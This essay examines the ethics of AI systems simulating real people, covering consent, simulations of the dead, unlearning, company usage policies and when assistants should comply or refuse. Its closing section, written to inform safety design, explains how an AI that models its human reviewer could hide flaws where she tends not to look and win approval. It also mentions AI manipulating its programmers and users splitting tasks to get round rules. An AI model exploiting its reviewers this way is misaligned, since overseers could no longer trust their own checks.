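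Public figures have to accept scrutiny of what they do in public. A model that is trained on a senator's votes and speeches and predicts the next vote is useful to voters, much like a well-informed columnist. A model that predicts whether the senator would break down under personal attacks goes beyond the public role, and its most likely users are people planning such attacks.

American psychiatrists have had a rule about a similar boundary since 1973. During the 1964 presidential campaign, the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was psychologically fit to be president. About 2,400 replied, and 1,189 said no, some adding diagnoses of a man they had never met. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won. Under the Goldwater Rule, the American Psychiatric Association allows its members to discuss psychiatric questions in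 general, but considers it unethical to offer a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorisation to make the statement. In 2017 its ethics committee clarified that this covers comments on behaviour or emotional state as well as diagnoses.

The examination requirement makes mistakes less likely, while the authorisation requirement protects the person's confidences. A politician's consent would therefore not be enough for a psychiatrist who had only seen him on television. By analogy, someone who wanted to publish an AI model's verdict on a senator's mental state would need the senator's permission and evidence, which hardly anyone could supply, that the model was accurate about that senator in particular.

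The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater Rule restricts what psychiatrists say professionally, not what they think, so it doesn't support banning private models. Its critics argue that it silences the people best qualified to warn the public about a dangerous leader. That objection is weaker for a model built from speeches, because voters can read the speeches themselves. But a similar rule for models would be harder to enforce, because the association can discipline its members, while anyone can publish what a chatbot predicts about a senator.

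### How people feel about being copied

The available surveys suggest that many people would not be happy to have a model of themselves, so a company could not reasonably presume consent and leave objectors to opt out.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) asked crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, about digital twins that could take over some of their work. Although 60.7% said the twin's recommendations often matched their own choices, only 48.9% were interested in using one, while 28.4% were unsure and 22.8% were unlikely to. When asked about owning their twins and earning money from them, 37.5% considered this harmful to privacy and 28.4% considered it beneficial. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only about 88 people, so the results are rough.

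*Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) surveyed 1,001 people in Dubai. Of these, 64.5% favoured robot avatars as extra bodies for people with reduced mobility. For digital immortality, 35.2% rejected the idea and 30.0% were neutral, leaving about a third who accepted it.

In 2023 Patrick Yung Kang Lee and colleagues interviewed 20 people about fictional scenarios involving AI clones. Many feared that others would exploit a clone or that it would displace the person it copied, a reaction the researchers named "doppelganger-phobia".

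Explicit permission greatly affects whether people find it acceptable to digitally recreate someone who has died. In another 2023 study, the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 American adults about a young woman who had died in a car accident and whose family and friends could have a digital version of her. 58% found this acceptable if she had consented in advance, compared with 3% if she had refused. Most respondents (59%) did not want anyone to recreate them after their own death.

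### The dead

If Ana died, her sister might want to talk to the model. Ana could no longer agree or object, and its replies could not upset her. Philosophers disagree about whether the model could still wrong her.

The ancient philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for us because we no longer exist once it comes. On this view nobody can harm the dead, and only the living, such as a brother who finds the model painful, would have a complaint about it.

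Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher replied that the victim is the person who was once alive. If Ana spent her life building a reputation for honesty and a company uses her copy to sell fake medicine after her death, something she worked for and cared about has failed, even though the company's act doesn't reach back in time to hurt her. The same would be true if she had still been alive and never found out.

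One can also defend duties to the dead without settling whether the dead can be harmed. Most of us care what happens to our names and letters after we die, so we have good reason to insist on a rule that survivors respect the wishes of the dead, just as we can insist on a rule against strangers napping in our beds. This is the easiest of the three positions to defend, though it probably weakens as the dead person becomes more remote.

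Some people may want a copy of themselves to survive them. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2024) argues that such copies could provide some of what people want from a longer life, such as keeping up relationships, even if they don't literally extend anyone's existence. Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, replies that a copy is permanently open to abuse. A company could make it advertise products or promote causes that the dead person hated, and since the copy might last for centuries, Zohny thinks the potential harm has no limit.

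The first half of this reply is convincing, but the second is less so. A copy that feels nothing doesn't suffer through those centuries. If the harm lies in defeating what Ana cared about, an advertisement 800 years from now would probably matter much less than one that her children saw. Refusing to make a copy also protects her less than Zohny suggests, because anyone who has her messages can make one later.

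The law gives little guidance on who may decide for the dead. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) points out that the GDPR's preamble excludes the dead from the regulation's protection, although member states can make their own rules. American health privacy law protects medical records for 50 years after death. Spitale and Germani want the dead person to have stated their intention while alive, the user to agree, and the family or estate to look after the result. They add that someone may be happy for relatives to read their diary but not for an AI to use it to make new statements in their name.

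The consent of the person who uses the model is easy to overlook. Michael Bommer, a German man with terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases and talked about his life so that the company Eternos could build a speaking version of him. Shi and DiFranzo note that his wife was unsure whether she would use it. Bommer's consent to the company's use of his voice did not commit her to keep listening to it.

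When a dead person left no instructions, having been close to them seems to justify some ways of simulating them, but not all. Joshua Barbeau used old messages to create a chatbot of his late fiancée, Jessica Pereira, and talked to it in private. Shi and DiFranzo found no record that she had authorised this, but Barbeau at least knew her well. The people who made videos of the late singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans had no such connection to him, and his father demanded that the videos be taken down.

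Families can also go too far. In 2025 relatives of Christopher Pelkey, who had been killed in a road-rage incident, had an AI likeness of him address his killer at the sentencing in Arizona. It expressed forgiveness, and the judge said he loved it. The family may well have been right about what Pelkey would have said. But a relative could have told the killer in court, "I think he would have forgiven you", which would have given the judge the same information without attributing to Pelkey a decision he never made.

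Danaher and Nyholm suggest a waiting period before anyone may copy the dead without their consent, similar to copyright, which often lasts about 70 years after death. A fixed period won't suit every case. *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, by Kozlovski and Makhortykh, applies the permissibility principle to duplicates of Holocaust survivors. A survivor who recorded testimony wanted people to hear those words, perhaps for centuries. But a duplicate answers questions the survivor never heard, and a single invented detail could help Holocaust deniers, however much time has passed.

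Existing services rarely explain how they handle any of this. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 products, mostly memorial services for people or pets, but also tools for copying living people. For 82 of them, information about consent or authority was absent or vague. Fifty-three took the uploader's word that the person represented had agreed. Some may have better safeguards that they don't publish, but a brother who objected to a model of Ana would have no way to know.

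### Changing your mind after copies exist

If Ana agreed to the model and regrets it two years later, the company's options depend on how it built the model. If the model is a folder of messages and instructions, deleting the folder and its backups is enough. If the company fine-tuned a language model on Ana alone, it can delete that version and keep the original.

The difficult case is a single model trained on the messages of hundreds of employees. Ana's influence is spread across its internal settings, and the only sure way to remove it is to train the model again without her messages. Developers can reduce the retraining by dividing the data among several smaller models from the start, so that they have to retrain only one. Quicker "unlearning" methods adjust a finished model so that it no longer produces certain material, but they are less dependable. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues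 found that models treated with some of these methods retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge that was supposed to be removed. When they compressed the models, a routine step that reduces the computing resources needed to run them, the figure rose to 83%.

Under the GDPR, Ana can withdraw her consent at any time, and this must be as easy as giving it. The company must then erase her data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. It must also tell anyone it shared the data with about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Her withdrawal does not make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators can order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission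 required the photo app company Everalbum in 2021 to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos.

No order can be enforced against a copy that nobody knows about. Zohny points out that someone can copy a duplicate without having the file, by interviewing it at length and training a new model on the answers. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the duplicate has to answer questions to be useful. It also doesn't get tired as a person would, so the interview can go on all night.

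If Ana withdraws her consent, it seems fair to let the company keep the answers it already has but require it to stop generating more. The company might object that it paid her for the model and built a service around it, and that authors can't recall books from people's shelves. But a book contains only what its author wrote, whereas the model keeps producing new answers in Ana's manner. She might have to return part of the fee, as long as the sum is not so large that she can't afford to change her mind.

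Before she agrees, the company should also tell her how limited the effect of withdrawing her consent may be. If it plans to give the model to clients who will run it on their own computers, it can honestly promise only to stop using the model and to ask the clients to stop too.

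## How an AI system should answer requests to simulate named people

Ana's manager can get some of what a predictive model of Ana offers without building one, by pasting twenty of Ana's emails into an ordinary AI assistant and asking how she would react to an offer of €1,200. If the assistant answers as Ana, it acts as a model of her until the conversation ends. Ana does not know this is happening, so her protection depends on how the assistant responds, which depends largely on the rules its developer has written.

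### What the companies' rules cover

AI companies publish two kinds of rules. Usage policies tell customers what they may do with a product, and customers who break them can lose access. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the AI itself should behave, and the companies train their models to behave that way. Neither company's usage policy bans simulating real people as such.

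OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also forbid impersonation, non-consensual intimate content, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. One clause forbids evaluating people by personal traits or inferring sensitive attributes, which would stop the manager from asking about Ana's illness. Another forbids inferring anyone's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Taken literally, it would stop an employee from asking whether the boss sounds annoyed in an email, which OpenAI almost certainly does not intend. The clause closely resembles a ban in the EU's AI Act aimed at employers who monitor their staff.

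Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits impersonating real people to mislead an audience or falsely attribute content to them, but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's privacy rules depend more on the customer's purpose than OpenAI's do. For example, customers may not compile a dossier on someone in order to harass, intimidate or surveil them, or target people without consent by analysing their communications, even those collected earlier. The clause on communications might cover a model of Ana, but it is in a section on surveillance and policing, so a manager could argue that it doesn't apply to office email.

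Both companies can make exceptions for governments. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions by contract for certain government customers, and OpenAI can approve intelligence uses after a review. A tool like the CIA's virtual foreign leaders therefore might not break either policy.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) makes privacy a root rule, which no customer can override. The assistant must not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online. It can give a user the phone number of the mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number. It must also refuse to write a letter that plays on "my neighbor John's insecurities" to turn him against the mayor. The rule against such letters covers only political views, so it wouldn't protect John from a similar letter about selling his car. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec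 in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, and mention no change to these rules.

The Model Spec contains an important exception for material that the user supplies. The assistant should generally agree to translate, summarise or reorganise it, even if it contains other people's private details, and should assume that the user has the right to share it. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and gets back a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. But the assistant may not add disallowed content or infer missing parts. The exception therefore covers summarising Ana's emails but not writing a new email in her voice, though it is less clear that any rule forbids this.

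Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, leaves more to the AI's judgment. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions, none of them about simulating people. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should weigh privacy along with many other values, such as creative expression and access to information.

Character.AI, where users create chatbots and share them publicly, prohibits impersonation and reminds users that its characters are not real people. The ban on impersonation is hard to apply because a character with a real person's name could be a joke, a fan's tribute or a malicious copy.

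### Whether the products follow the rules

The companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* contains a similar warning.

A sensible consent rule can still fail. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in autumn 2025, living people had to opt in before anyone could use their voice or likeness. Users still made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after he complained (MacRumors, *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*, 2025). The opt-in rule didn't protect the dead. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda called videos of her father "not what he'd want" (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made disrespectful ones.

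Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* describes the measures OpenAI reported in March 2026, including visible and invisible marks of origin on every video. These marks can show that a video is synthetic, but not whether the person in it agreed to be depicted.

Chat services have had similar failures. In October 2024 Drew Crecente discovered a Character.AI chatbot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who had been murdered in 2006. The company deleted it and confirmed that it broke the rule against impersonation, but the rule had not prevented its publication. In August 2025 Reuters found flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities on Meta's platforms, including at least three made by a Meta employee. Meta allowed such characters if their makers labelled them as parodies, but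 some had no label. In Reuters's tests, the bots often insisted that they were the real celebrities.

These incidents are more than a year old, and they show that violations happened but not how often. Ren's tests with portraits suggest that putting an explicit rule about authorisation in the prompt would partly help. However, those tests included licence records, and a user who asks an assistant to imitate a colleague will rarely have any.

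### What should affect the answer

An AI system should consider what the user is asking for when deciding whether to simulate a real person. A rule against all such simulations would be simple to follow, but it would stop a student from arguing with a simulated David Hume.

The source of the material matters because people who publish a book expect strangers to use it, whereas people who send a private message usually don't. The assistant should also consider what its answer would reveal, since it could infer Ana's illness from remarks that were never secret. What the user will do next matters too. If the manager is about to phone Ana about money, she will bear the consequences of the simulation, whereas a historian's attempt to understand a minister's resignation probably won't affect the minister.

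The user knows that a machine wrote the output, but any label saying so is lost when someone copies the text into an email, and other people may then take it for the simulated person's own words. Requests about sex, health or grief need more caution than requests about office routines, because people have stronger reasons to control who deals with such matters and how. Consent can make a simulation acceptable within the limits the person agreed to. A public role also opens someone to scrutiny, but only of what they do in that role.

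An AI system should not simply add up the factors for and against a request, because one of them can be decisive. A stalker's request to simulate a celebrity would be unacceptable even if it relied entirely on public posts. The relationship between the user and the target also affects how serious a factor is. Ana's manager controls her bonus, so it is more worrying for the manager to rehearse against a simulation of Ana than for Ana to rehearse asking the manager for the bonus.

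### Simulations an assistant should provide

A student who wants to debate miracles with Hume should get a lively opponent. Hume died in 1776, his arguments are in print, and nobody will think he wrote the replies. The assistant's main duty is accuracy. Kassis found that simply telling an AI agent to act as an expert made it more likely to credit the expert with positions they hadn't taken, so the assistant should consult Hume's writings where it can and tell the student when it is extrapolating. It also shouldn't make his views more palatable than they were. Hume wrote in a footnote that he suspected Black people were naturally inferior to whites. A student who asks the simulated Hume about race should learn this, and the assistant can step out of character to explain it.

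An assistant should also help users satirise a head of government. If a user wants a speech in which the prime minister announces a public inquiry into missing biscuits, the assistant should write it, because the prime minister's habit of ordering inquiries is a fair subject and ridicule is one of the ways people hold leaders to account. The satire may be unkind and needn't be balanced, but it should be marked more clearly when it could pass for news. For example, a realistic statement that the banks will close tomorrow could cause a panic if somebody removed the heading "satire". The assistant could decline to write that statement and offer a version absurd enough for readers to recognise as satire without the heading.

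Rehearsing a hard conversation with one's boss is a less obvious case, because the user will apply what she learns to the person being simulated. Suppose Ana has started her new job and wants to tell her boss that she can't keep taking evening calls. She describes him as impatient and fond of interrupting, and asks the assistant to play him. The assistant should agree, because she is using what she learned by working with him, she wants to explain a real problem, and he can still refuse. It should also tell her that it is guessing how he would respond.

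It could also offer to play a generic boss, writing, "I'll play a manager who is short of staff and dislikes surprises. I can't predict what yours will do." Ana loses little with this partial answer. The twins that Wang and colleagues analysed were almost useless for predicting which people would respond to a particular wording, so a simulation of her actual boss might only give her false confidence. She would probably prepare better by practising with one manager who agrees, another who changes the subject and a third who gets angry.

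Her request would become objectionable if she uploaded the boss's private messages and asked how to use his divorce to make him give in. The assistant could still help her explain why the calls are a problem, without looking for his weak points.

The same partial answer works less well for Ana's former manager. Playing a generic employee would protect the contents of her emails, but the manager could still use the rehearsal to find a way to pay her €1,200 when the company owes her €3,000. The assistant should help the manager calculate what the company owes and explain it to her. If the amount is in dispute, the assistant can play an employee who argues for the full bonus. This would test the manager's reasons without searching for the lowest sum Ana might accept.

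### Requests to refuse, wholly or in part

Suppose a man uploads three years of messages from a former girlfriend and asks the assistant to reply as her. The messages are intimate, she wrote them in confidence, and she hasn't agreed to be imitated. The assistant should decline to imitate her. It can still help him read the messages, find the point where the couple began to argue, or write a letter he won't send, and it can play a fictional friend who listens to him.

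A man who asks an AI assistant to write new messages from his ex-partner might object that novelists have always based characters on former lovers. They have, and the assistant should help him write a story about the breakup. But a story has an ending and an author who decides what every character does. An open-ended supply of new messages from her is harder to justify, however sad he is. The request might be acceptable if she had died and her wishes were unknown, since the bereaved have a different claim to such a conversation. Even then, the assistant should be careful not to present its words as things she would have wanted to tell him.

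Another user asks what would put the most pressure on a named journalist who is investigating his company. The assistant should refuse, even if all the material is public. Readers may criticise her articles because she published them, but her debts, her fears and her children's school are unrelated to her published work. Anthropic prohibits compiling information on people to intimidate them, and OpenAI prohibits intimidation and exploiting vulnerabilities. The assistant can still help the company in legitimate ways, such as summarising the journalist's past reporting, predicting her interview questions, or drafting a request for a correction.

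A user who asks an AI system to simulate a reporter might claim to be her editor, trying to find out how others could threaten her. An editor with that aim can do the exercise with her, or ask for a general checklist for reporters at risk. Neither requires the assistant to give a stranger a list of her weaknesses.

The last request is for sexual role-play as an acquaintance. Anthropic bans erotic chats altogether, and OpenAI bans non-consensual intimate content. A service that permits erotica should still refuse to play a real acquaintance who hasn't agreed. The argument from private messages applies only if the user supplies them. If he gives only her first name and job, the system barely models her, and the role-play is more like a private fantasy.

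Even then, a company has good reason not to sell sexual imitations of people on request. Most of the people imitated would object, and a user who is refused loses little, because an invented adult character offers nearly everything except the connection to a real woman. But the character has to be a different person. Changing the woman's name while keeping her workplace, appearance and way of talking would be the same role-play.

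### The case against strict limits

Imagining how someone else sees things is one of the most useful ways to prepare to speak to them. A son who practises telling his father that he is leaving the family firm may realise that what he planned to say sounds angry, and a nurse may find a kinder way to give bad news. An assistant that refused whenever a user mentioned a real person would deprive users of this help. The people they mentioned would also lose out, because users would speak to them less considerately.

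Strict limits would also damage satire and history. Biographers have to speculate about motives, and a ban on unflattering portrayals would mostly benefit people with something to hide. Companies recognise the danger of refusing too much. The Model Spec, for example, classes it as a violation if the assistant refuses to give out the phone number of a mayor's office by claiming it can't share private information about public figures. The best reply to these objections is to restrict particular uses and offer partial answers, as in the cases above, but this doesn't meet them completely, because an assistant judging thousands of borderline requests will sometimes refuse legitimate satire.

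The hardest objection is that an assistant can't check a user's purpose. A man who wants to frighten a journalist can claim to be writing a novel about a journalist. In the Model Spec's section on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells the assistant never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to comply. OpenAI gives little reason for this, but the obvious one is that dishonest users will lie and honest users may feel accused. The assistant can't check claims of consent either. If a user asks the assistant to change his own political views, the Model Spec allows general arguments but not tailored persuasion, because otherwise a user could pretend to be the person he wanted to manipulate.

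When an AI system doesn't know who is asking, Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining the whole range of people who might send the same message. Suppose 1,000 people ask the assistant to play their boss, and 20 of them plan to use the rehearsal to bully or deceive him. Playing the actual boss instead of a generic one is worth 1 unit to each honest user and adds 10 units of harm for each dishonest one. The benefit is 980 units and the harm is 200, so the assistant should usually agree. Suppose another 1,000 people ask what would pressure a named journalist. If 900 are just curious, they lose perhaps 0.1 units each from a refusal, or 90 in total. If each of the other 100 could use the answer to do 50 units of harm, the total harm is 5,000 units, so the assistant should usually refuse.

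The numbers are invented, but they show that the share of dishonest users matters less than how much harm each could do and how much honest users would lose by getting a partial answer. But with enough amused users, the sum could favour a sexual imitation of Ana that distressed only her. Other people's enjoyment doesn't cancel a wrong to one person, so this kind of weighing should apply only to requests that don't already wrong the target.

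A determined user can switch to an open-weight model on his own computer, where no company can refuse. This makes refusals less effective, but they still stop some people, because many act on impulse and give up when something becomes inconvenient. A company is also responsible for what its own product does, even if the user could have found a worse one. Users can also get round the rules by dividing a task into innocent-looking steps. Summarising someone's posts, searching the web and comparing two profiles are all ordinary requests, yet together they can identify an anonymous writer. An assistant working on a long task therefore has to consider the combined effect of the steps.

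### What an assistant should know about its own user

An AI assistant also models the person it is talking to. The user has chosen to use it, and often wants it to remember things, so the case for modelling is stronger than it is for Ana. But the assistant uses this model to shape every reply to the user, who can't easily see how.

Some inferences about users are justified. In an example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who is out of work and behind on the rent asks where to buy a rope. The assistant should recognise a possible risk of suicide and respond with support instead of a list of shops. Like Ana's manager, the assistant infers something sensitive from harmless facts, but it does so to protect the user, at a time when the user may need help. It needn't announce a diagnosis, and the study of teenagers' Instagram messages is a good reason for caution, because the models were poor at inferring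 how the teenagers felt. If the user only wanted to tie down a tarpaulin, correcting the mistake takes a few seconds.

Age is another example. OpenAI has instructed its models to take extra care with teenagers on subjects such as romantic or sexualised role-play. This can work only if the service knows or estimates a user's age. Estimating age for this purpose seems reasonable, provided that adults can correct the estimate and the company doesn't use it to sell them things.

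Remembering an inference needs more justification than making one. If a user asks for gluten-free lunch recipes, the assistant can suggest packed lunches without recording that the user's child has coeliac disease. If the fact would be useful later, the assistant can ask whether to save it. A stored guess should stay marked as a guess, because otherwise the assistant may later treat a mistake as fact. Sensitive notes should also expire unless the user renews them, since someone who asked about divorce lawyers two years ago may not want to see the subject again in holiday suggestions.

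When users ask what the assistant has stored about them, it should tell them everything, including its inferences, and let them delete any of these. A summary that lists only their favourite foods would be misleading if the system had also recorded that they seem lonely. But the assistant should be careful about raising such matters unprompted, since a partner or colleague may be looking at the screen.

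Some of what an AI assistant stores will concern people other than its user. If Ben tells his assistant that his marriage to Carla is ending, the assistant also learns something about Carla, who may never have used the service. It can use this information to help Ben, but it shouldn't reveal it to a colleague who shares his account or combine it with what Carla's friends have told the assistant. The Model Spec supports part of this by telling the assistant to treat private content as confidential when nobody has marked what it may share.

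The greatest temptation is to use the model to influence the user. A company could predict which remark would keep Ana from cancelling her subscription and have the assistant make it. Anthropic's constitution contains a good test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant could comfortably tell Ana "I kept this short because you told me you were busy," but not "I mentioned your late mother because you tend to stay when you feel guilty." OpenAI also has a root rule against relationships with users that undermine their capacity or desire for human relationships. A company can break that rule without saying anything false, just by learning what makes each user come back.

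### Designing AI that doesn't model people in detail

The rules so far are for an AI that can model people in detail but sometimes declines to. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced AI with little ability to do so.

In the mid-2010s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described a "behaviorist genie", an AI that carries out particular tasks on command but cannot model minds in more detail than an approved class of simple models allows. It might become superb at designing materials or machines while understanding people only crudely. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for the limit was that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious and suffer. Another, which applies even to models that feel nothing, was that an AI that understands its programmers very well is better able to deceive and manipulate them.

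Yudkowsky acknowledged that this would be a severe restriction. It would rule out many ways for an AI to learn what people want, and it might be difficult to find a useful class of models that wasn't dangerous.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a related argument in "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019). They were concerned with AI that models human preferences or behaviour in general, not just particular individuals, and asked researchers to put more effort into approaches that avoid such modelling. Their best argument is that modelling people makes an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city and people find the design convincing. Their approval is good evidence that the design is sound if the AI has no model of people. But an AI with such a model may have produced a design that is good at winning approval, and the people checking it will find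 it hard to tell the difference.

The argument is especially strong when the AI has a model of the individual who checks its work. Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 designs have a serious flaw, and an engineer catches 80 of the flawed designs. She approves the 900 good designs and 20 bad ones, so about 2% of the approved designs are flawed. Then suppose the AI has learned from her past decisions where she tends not to look, and its flaws end up there because designs with flaws in those places were approved in training. If she catches only 20 of the flawed designs, she approves the other 80, and about 8% of the approved designs are flawed. Her approval rate rises from 92% to 98%, so the AI seems to have improved.

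Kumar and Garrabrant also describe the difficulties of building AI without human models. An AI can hardly design a transport system without information about when people travel or how far they will walk. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. An AI without human models might also be so much less useful than its competitors that companies would not build it.

The last point has become stronger since 2019. Today's leading assistants are close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky described, because they learn from human writing and then from people's ratings of their answers. Some specialised systems, such as those that predict protein structures, are exceptions, but they can't write a reference.

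Ignorance of people also has dangers. An assistant that couldn't predict that Ana would be hurt by a message in her name would have less reason to refuse to write it. A defender of the proposals can answer that this prediction takes only general knowledge of people, since almost anyone would be hurt. Most everyday help also takes only general knowledge, and in many digital-twin experiments, data on the individual added little to what the language model had already learned about people in general.

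A developer could therefore have its assistant rely on what it knows about people in general unless a user's request gives it a good reason to model a particular person. The developer could also withhold its reviewers' names and past decisions from the AI they check, and bring in new reviewers whose habits the AI has had no chance to learn. These measures would give less protection than Yudkowsky wanted, because even an AI that knows nothing about a particular reviewer can exploit mistakes that nearly all reviewers make.
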